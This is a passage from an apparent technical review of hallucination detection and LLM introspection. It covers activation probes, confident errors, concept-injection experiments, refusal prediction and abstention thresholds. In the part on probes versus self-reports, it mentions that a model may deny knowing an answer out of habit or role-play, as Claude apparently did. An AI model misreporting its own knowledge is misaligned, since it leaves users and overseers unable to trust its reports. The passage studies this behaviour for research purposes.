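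Simple clues include a topic the model is bad at or a yes-or-no format that makes lucky guesses likely. Gaps in the answer key are also clues, because they occur in certain topics. One question set lists only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician, so the answer "mathematics" would count as an error.

Seo and colleagues then removed the topic clues by testing on topics absent from the training data. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B on ParaRel, which has short questions, and Explain, which requires longer answers.

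| | Probe on activations | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, shared topics | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Explain, shared topics | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Seo and colleagues treat the gap between the two columns as the part that comes from the model's own knowledge. The gap grew from 6 to 13 points on ParaRel and shrank from 15 to 7 on Explain. This measure is rough because AUROC is harder to improve near the top of its scale. Still, the probe beat the text classifier in every row, so it uses some information beyond the question, though far less than one might assume from a score of 0.89.

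A much simpler signal did slightly better on the new ParaRel topics. When Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word, the probabilities of its top choices for that word predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73.

### Clues in the answer

Detectors that run after the model answers can also use the text of the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of logical premises. They compared probes on the activations with a classifier that uses ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

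They first labelled an answer correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. On new problems, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.87 and the probes 0.86. Two strong language models then judged the answers more carefully, which reduced the share counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these stricter labels, the features had an AUROC of 0.95 on answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, and the probes only 0.82. Adding the activations to the features did not improve the result.

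The small models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so their mistakes were obvious. The loose labels also made it harder to tell whether a signal measured correctness. For example, a longer answer has more chances to contain the keywords, so anything in the activations that reflects length will seem to predict correctness. Testing on new problems doesn't reveal this error if the same rule labels them.

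Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work on answers based on documents. Their training and test data follow the same labelling convention, so the test scores cannot show whether the probes detect unsupported claims or only follow that convention. The probes also scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval, a separate set of questions, which makes it less likely that they only follow the convention.

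Villuri and colleagues conclude that this kind of experiment can't show that the activations contain useful information, but they don't rule it out. Their result may also exaggerate the problem for factual questions, where the visible answer should contain fewer clues about whether it is correct. A wrong birth date, for example, has the same length and format as a right one.

### Errors that look like recall inside the model

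Cheang and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026) tested whether probes detect truth or recall. They put 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name.

To measure this, they blocked attention from the name to the last token of the prompt. The model then had to continue "The name of the father of … is" with little information about whose father it was. If $P$ is the set of probabilities for the next token before blocking and $Q$ the set after it, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

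$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $D$ is zero if blocking changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

Cheang and colleagues used the average $D$ for correct answers as their threshold. Wrong answers above it are *associated* errors, because the model relied on the name about as much as it does when it is right, and those below it are *unassociated* errors. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The threshold is fairly strict, so some errors with a weaker link to the name count as unassociated.

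They trained and tested detectors on each kind of error separately, always against correct answers:

| AUROC | Associated, LLaMA | Unassociated, LLaMA | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
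| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every detector did much worse on associated errors than on the other kind. If the probes detected truth, they should have found both kinds about equally well. At one threshold, the best probe caught 60% of associated errors while wrongly flagging 32% of correct answers.

The activations suggest why a probe detects unassociated errors more easily than associated ones. When little information about the name reaches the last token, the activation there mostly reflects the wording of the question, which many questions share. Unassociated errors therefore have similar activations, and a probe can learn to recognize them. Correct answers and associated errors both carry information about a particular person, so their activations are spread out and the two groups overlap.

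This result partly follows from the sorting, which selects errors in which attention to the name matters as much as in correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token directly, and found that both mattered for associated errors in much the same way as for correct answers.

The same overlap limits what training can do. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered incorrectly and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. When the incorrect answers were unassociated errors, the trained model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it had not learned to tell these two groups apart. When the incorrect answers were associated errors, it refused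 only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

Associated errors are uncommon in the full set but matter more for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages:

| LLaMA-3-8B | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular group | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
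| Most popular group | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

For the most popular people, the error rate is 48%, and 14 of those percentage points are errors of a kind that detectors tend to miss. If users mostly ask about well-known people and places, a detector will do worse in practice than on a test full of obscure names. Claude may have made this kind of error when it wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy, since the familiar name switched off the refusal.

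### Errors the model repeats

Another way to find confident errors is to ask a model the same question many times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question in addition to the greedy answer. They call an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers mean the same thing and are wrong.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors should therefore make up a larger share of all errors as models improve.

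Tan and colleagues tested detectors on four models, with equal numbers of repeated and varying errors. The table gives the range of AUROC over a trivia question set and a science question set.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
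| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy falls to chance or below because correct answers sometimes vary, while repeated errors by definition do not. The probes also get worse but stay well above 0.5. This is some of the best evidence for the probes, because a probe that measured only consistency would fail as badly as semantic entropy. Topic clues could still explain part of the remaining score, especially on familiar questions, and the comparison did not include a text-only classifier.

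A second model can help because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the answering model with a probe on another model that reads the answer, the AUROC for detecting repeated errors rose to between 0.79 and 0.93.

Some of this gain has little to do with self-knowledge and comes from using a better-informed model to check the answers. When Qwen2.5-72B checked science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's activations.

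*The Detectability Gap* (2026) also reports that confidently repeated errors form a distinct group and are harder to detect. The prompts that produce them vary by model, so a tester can't reuse one model's list of such errors to test another.

Repeated errors and associated errors overlap but are not the same. Cheang and colleagues tested a consistency measure on LLaMA's associated errors and got an AUROC of 0.62, which is poor but better than chance, so some of these errors must vary from one sample to the next.

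### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

Training a model to predict its own accuracy might make it better at spotting confident errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this on ten open models with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They trained an adapter and a linear probe together to predict accuracy before the model answers, and excluded entire question categories from the training data.

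With multiple-choice questions, they could calculate both accuracy and consistency exactly. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over them. Suppose A is the correct option:

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
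| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second row is a confident error. A probe that tracks accuracy should score it near zero, while a probe that tracks consistency should score it as highly as the first row.

Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's prediction had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the measure also changed from stated confidence to the probe's prediction.

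The average hides differences between subjects. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some branches of medicine and tested on others, including ophthalmology. In ophthalmology, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high for many questions on which the model consistently chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

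On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test was close to the training data: it consisted of easy multiplication, and the models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, confidence followed consistency again. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

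Yax and colleagues suggest that models learn early in training to detect how concentrated their answers are, which works on any subject. The models later learn how well they do on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn from their record. Accurate predictions on questions similar to the training data may therefore come from the same topic clues that helped Seo and colleagues' text encoder, so they are weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

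The probe could have been copying the output, since it read activations at the end of the model, where the answer probabilities are nearly complete. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe halfway through the model. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency, so the model represents consistency well before it produces an answer.

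Tan and colleagues' probes did better on confident errors, perhaps because they read activations after the answer, when the model can compare a specific claim with everything else it has learned. Yax and colleagues' experiment is also limited to relatively small models that answer without reasoning.

### The case for a truth signal

Some experiments support the view that activations represent truth. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) gave three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters correct and false answers written in advance. A linear probe separated the correct answers from the false ones with an average AUROC of 0.952, while answer length scored only 0.51 to 0.61.

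Most of this signal lies along one direction, the difference between the average activations for correct and false answers. Removing that direction lowered the AUROC to 0.499, which is chance level, and using it alone gave 0.834. However, the direction differs between datasets. Lee and colleagues also limit their conclusions to this setting, where the model reads answers it did not produce.

A probe can classify a statement as true just because its words belong together. Negation is a good test for this, since "Paris is not in France" pairs names that belong together but is false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. Probes on early layers had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, as they would if they only detected familiar pairings. Probes on middle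 layers classified negated statements correctly, so those layers represent something closer to the meaning of the sentence.

A probe also needs varied training data to find a general signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets did well across tasks. The paper proposes that general directions for truth coexist with directions specific to one subject. This would explain why some studies find a signal that transfers well and others find almost none.

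The second half of Villuri and colleagues' study provides the most carefully controlled support. They gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 candidate conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half were valid, and the rest had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its visible answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

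A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96 on types of argument it had not been trained on. It still scored 0.90 when the invalid conclusion used essentially the same words in a different order. A measure of how many words the conclusion shares with the premises scored 0.76.

Plausibility accounts for some of the probe's performance. With the premises removed, a probe on the conclusion still scored 0.82 overall. But for conclusions that swap who does what, removing the premises lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.59, so the model must have been comparing those conclusions with the premises.

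In a maze task, the probe cannot rely on plausibility, because right and wrong positions are both just pairs of coordinates. The probe scored 0.70 on short paths. On long paths, which the model could not follow, it scored 0.58, so it did not find a strong signal when the model did not know the answer.

Most of the information was also available without a probe. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The model always said "YES" because that score was always higher, but the difference was smaller when the conclusion was invalid. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUROC was 0.98 using this difference and 0.99 using the probe. A probe may add little on a task like this if the developer can see output probabilities.

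### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

Even an accurate probe can mislead if a model can "know" an answer without giving it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for correct answers in the activations of eight models when they were about to answer wrongly. Each model had 1 to 8 billion parameters and answered 500 factual questions.

If the question asks where someone was born, the activation may give many cities high scores just because the answer has to be a city. Ruscio and Thompson therefore compared the first token of the correct answer with the first tokens of up to eight other answers to questions of the same type. They call a failure *readable* if the correct token scores higher than all the others in the middle layers, even though the model outputs a different token.

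By this standard, between 23% and 43% of failures were readable, depending on the model and the decoding method. With a trained probe, one of the three methods, 27% to 31% were readable. With the same probe trained on random labels, the figure was 10% to 15%, so a good part of the apparent knowledge would be expected by chance. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

Failures with readable answers were no easier to correct. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the final activation's support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers, that token ranked first in 83% to 92% of all failures, but slightly less often when the answer was readable than when it wasn't. The complete answer was right in only 30% to 38% of cases, because correcting one token doesn't fix the words that follow. The method also needs the correct answer in advance, so it can be used to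 study errors but not to prevent them.

Rephrasing gives more direct evidence that a model can hold a fact but fail to state it. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. When they copied the activation from the successful version into the model's later layers as it processed the failed version, the model produced the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activation came from a different question.

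*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar gap in a Claude model at a low effort setting. The model chose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and also answered direct questions about the facts that decide the choice. In about 61% of the cases where it chose wrongly, it answered both direct questions correctly. Complete ignorance of those facts accounted for at most 5.5% of the wrong choices.

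A probe could correctly detect that the model has a fact and still be wrong about whether its next answer will be correct. The tester has to decide whether the probe should measure if the model has the fact or if it will answer correctly.

### Checks to ask for

A product with a narrow, stable range of questions can use a probe that relies on topic clues, because the clues will keep working. Claiming that a probe measures a model's self-knowledge, or planning to use it on new subjects, requires stronger evidence than a single AUROC. Four checks cover most of the problems above.

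1. *Compare the probe with simple baselines.* These should include a classifier on the text of the question, the model's own output probabilities and, for detectors that run after the answer, features such as length and format. Only the improvement over the best of them counts as evidence for the probe. A copy of the probe trained on random labels shows how much it can find by chance.

2. *Hold out whole subjects.* A random split leaves topic clues in place, and even a new category can be too close, as easy multiplication was to easy addition. At least one test set should come from a different field.

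3. *Score confident errors separately.* The AUROC over all errors is an average over the different kinds, weighted by how common each one is. If a probe scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, its overall AUROC on LLaMA's answers would be 0.89, because only 16% of the errors are associated. Sampling 15 answers per question, as Tan and colleagues did, is a simpler way to find confident errors than blocking attention. The correct answers in the comparison should also be ones that the model repeats, so that consistency can't separate the two groups.

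4. *Use strict labels.* The answer key should accept every valid answer, and the grader should reject incomplete ones. People should check a sample of the grades, and the tester should repeat the analysis under a stricter rule. If the probe does much worse against the baselines under the stricter rule, its original score probably owed something to the labels. Villuri and colleagues' probes roughly matched the features of the visible answer under keyword matching, but fell well behind them under careful judging.

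## Whether the model can report its limits when asked

Training a probe takes labelled questions and access to the model's activations. Asking the model whether it knows the answer is simpler, and is often the only option for users of closed models.

When asked about its limits, a model produces its reply the same way as any other text. An internal signal affects the reply only if training has linked that signal to words like "I'm not sure", and that link is often weak. The small Qwen model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered "YES" to every conclusion, even though its activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones. Before Yax and colleagues trained their models, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

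### Correct reports from general knowledge

Even a correct report may not depend on the model's own state. Training text describes how language models invent citations and get obscure details wrong. Like a person who had read the same text, a model could use this to correctly doubt its answer about a minor basketball player's birth date, without any information about whether it has stored the date.

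*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports some quick experiments on how recent models describe themselves. Without the hidden instructions that normally name the model, Claude and OpenAI models could identify their family but not their version or size. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of AI capability. Models that could search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. Variengien suspects that these self-descriptions come more from text about earlier models than from anything the models have learned about their own behaviour.

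Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

1. *Accuracy.* The report is true.
2. *Grounding.* The report depends on the state it describes, so a different state would lead to a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to say so does not meet this condition.
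3. *Internality.* The state affects the report inside the model. A model that rereads its own strange replies and concludes that something is wrong is only doing what any reader could do.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model represents the fact that it is in this state before it puts that fact into words.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the question follows the same logic.

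### Asking Gemma whether it knows a name

The features for known and unknown names allow a direct test of whether the model's reports are grounded. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given film, player, song or city, told it to answer yes or no, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". "Yes" scored higher even for unknown names, so Gemma leaned towards answering that it knew them.

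Adding the unknown-name direction at the last token of a known name made "Yes" less likely, and adding the known-name direction to an unknown name made it more likely. Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly. The reports therefore depend somewhat on the signal, but Ferrando and colleagues describe the effect as slight.

The same direction had a much larger effect on refusals, but that test also steered the tokens after the name, so the two results are not directly comparable.

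### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, who also led Anthropic's study of the Batkin and Karpathy questions, devised a more general test in 2025 called *concept injection*. It is a form of steering in which the researcher puts a known concept into the model's activations and checks whether the model reports it. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the method to neurosurgery.

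Lindsey got a vector for "all caps", for example, by recording Claude's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Lindsey added the vector at one layer in some trials and added nothing in control trials.

With the all-caps vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported none in the control trial. Claude reported the thought before writing anything that could reveal the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. The yes-or-no question also matters, because if Lindsey had asked what Claude was thinking about, a vector that promotes the word "love" could have made Claude complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without detecting anything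 unusual.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and only when Lindsey chose a suitable layer and strength.

In another experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's account of its own reply therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and not only on the text. A model would need to draw on its earlier activations in a similar way to report whether an answer it just gave was a guess.

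Lindsey stresses that this ability is highly unreliable and that models still usually fail. Injection puts the model in a situation unlike training or normal use, and the mechanism behind the ability may be shallow and narrow. When Claude does detect a concept, it may invent other details in its report, such as how intense the thought feels. None of the experiments directly shows that the fourth condition is met. They test whether a model notices something added to its activations, which may be quite different from noticing that a fact is missing.

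### How an open model detects the injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines the same ability in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, with 500 concepts. The table shows how often three versions of Gemma reported an injected thought:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40–42% | 42% |
| Chat model | 11% | 0% |
| Chat model with its refusal direction removed | 64% | 7% |

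The base model answered "yes" equally often whether or not a concept had been injected, so its answers gave no information about whether an injection had occurred. The chat model missed most injections but raised no false alarms. Removing the direction that produces refusals made it report far more injections, probably because training had taught it to deny having thoughts. Even then, it detected the injection and named the right concept in only 24% of trials, up from 5%. Adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the vector's training set, with no increase in false alarms.

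To see when the ability appears, the study tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After training on example replies, the model still reported thoughts more often without an injection than with one. It began to tell the two apart after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. When the researchers shuffled the labels on those pairs, the ability barely appeared.

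Some concept vectors may be detected because they happen to push the model towards "yes", but this can't be the whole explanation for the detections. The study took pairs of concepts that the model usually detects and injected the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. A single "yes" direction could trigger a report in only one of these cases, but in 23% of the pairs both injections did.

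Inside Gemma, one group of features responds to the disturbance and suppresses a second group that otherwise makes the model answer "No". This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for a familiar name suppress a default refusal. If the default is "No", the model will also answer "No" when its internal evidence is present but weak, so a denial is less informative than a positive report.

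### Other explanations for the detections

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that these detections may not be introspection. They found that models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input. The models may therefore be detecting that something is odd, but not that it happened inside them. Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did just as well, so this test doesn't show that the models had any special access to their activations.

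*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeats the injection experiments on a wide range of models and tests several explanations that do not involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models. Models also tend to deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, which affects how often they report anything. The strongest candidates for real introspection are closed models, which only their developers can test this way, so Shiller thinks researchers with that access need to show that their models differ from the open-weight ones.

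The two positions overlap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes the process as anomaly detection, and Singh and colleagues do not deny that models detect something. The two sides disagree over whether this detection counts as awareness of an internal state.

That matters less for preventing hallucinations than which errors the detection would catch. An unfamiliar name is unusual input, so a general detector of unusual input could help a model report that it doesn't know Wilson Brown. It would probably not help with Barack Obama and Chicago, because nothing about that input looks unusual.

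### Predicting its own refusals

Researchers can also ask a model to predict what it will do. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tests this for refusals on safety grounds. It uses 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons and fraud, each in three wordings and at one of five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, where it could not see its prediction.

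| Model | Correct predictions | Correct at confidence 5 | Share of predictions at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.3% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.4% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 89.8% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 76.3% | 79% |

Gondil also measured how well the predictions separate refused requests from answered ones, using

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of refused requests for which the model predicted a refusal, $F$ is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Llama's $d'$ of 3.29 was about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but Llama's accuracy was much lower because it predicted refusal far too often. A developer could correct for this bias.

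Predictions were worst for requests that a model refused only some of the time, with accuracy ranging from 56% to 79%. Gondil defines these as requests on which the model did the same thing 60% to 80% of the time, so an observer who knew only its usual response to each one would predict about as well.

The study doesn't compare the models' predictions with those of an outside predictor, but its figures allow a rough comparison. Models refused 0.3% of requests at level 3 and 57% at level 4. If they answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, a rule that predicts refusal only at levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time. That matches Sonnet 4's accuracy and exceeds that of GPT-5.2 and Llama. The models' predictions can still be useful, but a model could make most of them by judging how harmful a request is, without access to its own state.

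### Judging knowledge before and after answering

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 453 questions from two expert-level exams, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. In one task, the model answered a question and then gave its confidence in the answer as a percentage. In the other, it answered a question and was then asked in a separate conversation to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it could answer that question correctly. It couldn't see its earlier answer, so this was much like judging in advance.

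Li and colleagues score the confidence task by calibration. They sort the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and compute

$$s = 1 - \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{k}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $k$ is the total. A model that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence gets a perfect score, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

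The score for the yes-or-no task is the share of questions on which the model's judgement matches the result. Li and colleagues list a random baseline of 20.2%, but a coin toss would score 50% by their formula. A model that gets most of the questions wrong could score above 50% by always saying "No".

Li and colleagues also gave a smaller set of questions to 36 people. Only the yes-or-no task, which had 15 questions, measured self-awareness in this set. The 18 models scored between 29% (Claude 3 Haiku) and 63% (o4-mini) on it, and 12 scored below 50%. On questions this hard, a score below 50% probably means the model often said "Yes" and then got the answer wrong. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

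The lowest-scoring group of people scored 50.6% higher than the median model on self-awareness and 18.1% higher on metacognition, the category that includes the confidence task. The self-awareness gap may be overstated, because Li and colleagues assigned people a score of 100% for recognising their own writing after three people in a pilot made no errors.

### When to ask and when to read the activations

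Asking a model about its limits makes sense when a developer has no access to its activations. It works best on clear cases well covered in training, such as refusing an obviously harmful request. Before relying on the replies, the developer should check them against actual results and compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule that uses only the question. If the model's output probabilities are available, the gap between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can be more useful than the model's one-word answer.

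Reading the activations is a better choice than asking the model when the model is open and the developer has labelled questions from the subjects users will ask about. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, for example, did better than direct questions to the same model. The advantage is less certain on unfamiliar subjects, because a probe may rely on topic clues.

A probe's prediction and the model's own report sometimes disagree. If a well-tested probe predicts failure and the model says it knows the answer, the model probably has information about its limits that its reply doesn't reflect. If the probe predicts success and the model says it doesn't know, the model may know the answer and deny it out of a trained habit or because it is playing a role, as Claude did when it pretended to be a child. A disagreement doesn't show that the model is hiding anything. To find out whether the probe or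 the report is right, the developer has to collect questions on which they disagree and check the model's answers.

Even when a model reports that it knows the answer and the probe predicts success, the model may be making a confident error.

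## Setting a threshold for answering, looking up or declining

Every detector misses some errors and flags some correct answers. A product that uses one needs a cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points and declining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

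$$p - k(1-p) = p(1+k) - k$$

This is above zero, and therefore better than declining, when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

When $k = 1$, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When $k = 9$, the threshold is 90%. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time, answering scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points when $k = 1$, but 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point when $k = 9$.

The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which put the break-even point at 20%, the chance of a blind guess being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing a similar rule into the questions given to models. A threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, so a 75% threshold requires a penalty of 3. The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for this case, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.

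In practice, declining usually has a downside. If declining loses $d$ points, the threshold falls to $(k-d)/(1+k)$. With $k = 9$ and $d = 2$, the threshold is 70% instead of 90%.

### Calibrating the score

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks questions. The break-even rule compares a score with a fixed number, so the score also has to be *calibrated*. For example, the model should be right on about 90% of the questions that score 0.9. If it is right on only 70% of them and $k = 9$, it loses an average of 2 points per answer on those questions.

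To calibrate a probe, a developer needs labelled questions that played no part in training it. One method sorts these questions into groups by score and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its group. Another, Platt scaling, fits two numbers $a$ and $c$ in

$$p_{\text{calibrated}} = \sigma(a z + c), \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the fit gives $a = 0.5$ and $c = -0.6$, a raw score of 0.95 ($z = 2.94$) becomes a calibrated score of $\sigma(0.87) \approx 0.70$. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same as long as $a$ is positive.

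A developer setting a high cut-off needs plenty of questions scoring near it. With only 50 questions scoring around 0.9, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 4 percentage points, so the developer can't confidently tell 90% accuracy from 85%.

### What a cut-off gives up

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a system attempts. For example, a model might have calibrated scores for 1,000 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 400 questions, 80% on each of 200, 60% on each of another 200 and 20% on each of the last 200.

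| Cut-off | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers | Right answers lost | Points, $k = 1$ | Points, $k = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 700 | 300 | 70% | 0 | 400 | −2,000 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 660 | 140 | 82.5% | 40 | 520 | −600 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 540 | 60 | 90% | 160 | 480 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 380 | 20 | 95% | 320 | 360 | 200 |

The best cut-off is 0.5 when $k = 1$ and 0.9 when $k = 9$, as the rule predicts. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 120 wrong answers and 280 right ones.

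The rule applies to each question, and applying it to the average over all answers is an easy mistake. In the row for 0.7, 90% of the answers are right, which matches the threshold for $k = 9$, but the system's total score is zero. The 200 questions with an 80% chance of a right answer lose a point each on average, which cancels out the points from the safer questions.

As with halting an answer in progress, moving the cut-off only exchanges one kind of loss for another.

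### Guarantees and their limits

*Conformal methods* choose a cut-off that comes with a mathematical guarantee. In one version, the developer decides what share $\alpha$ of questions the system may answer wrongly, collects $n$ labelled questions, and finds the lowest cut-off at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 questions and $\alpha = 5\%$, the system can give at most 49 wrong answers on the calibration set. The chance that it answers the next question wrongly is then no more than 5%. This holds however bad the score is, because a bad score only makes the system decline more questions.

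The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that attempts 200 of the 999 questions and gets 49 wrong satisfies it, even though about a quarter of its answers are false. Limiting the error rate among the answers given requires a different procedure.

It also depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that future questions resemble the calibration set so closely that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. A new group of users or a major news event can break this assumption, and the developer has to recalibrate after an update to the model.

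Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate across all questions. Suppose a medical assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. It might have made 18 errors on 900 general questions (2%) and 32 on 100 questions about drug interactions (32%). Someone who asks only about drug interactions would face the 32% error rate despite the low average.

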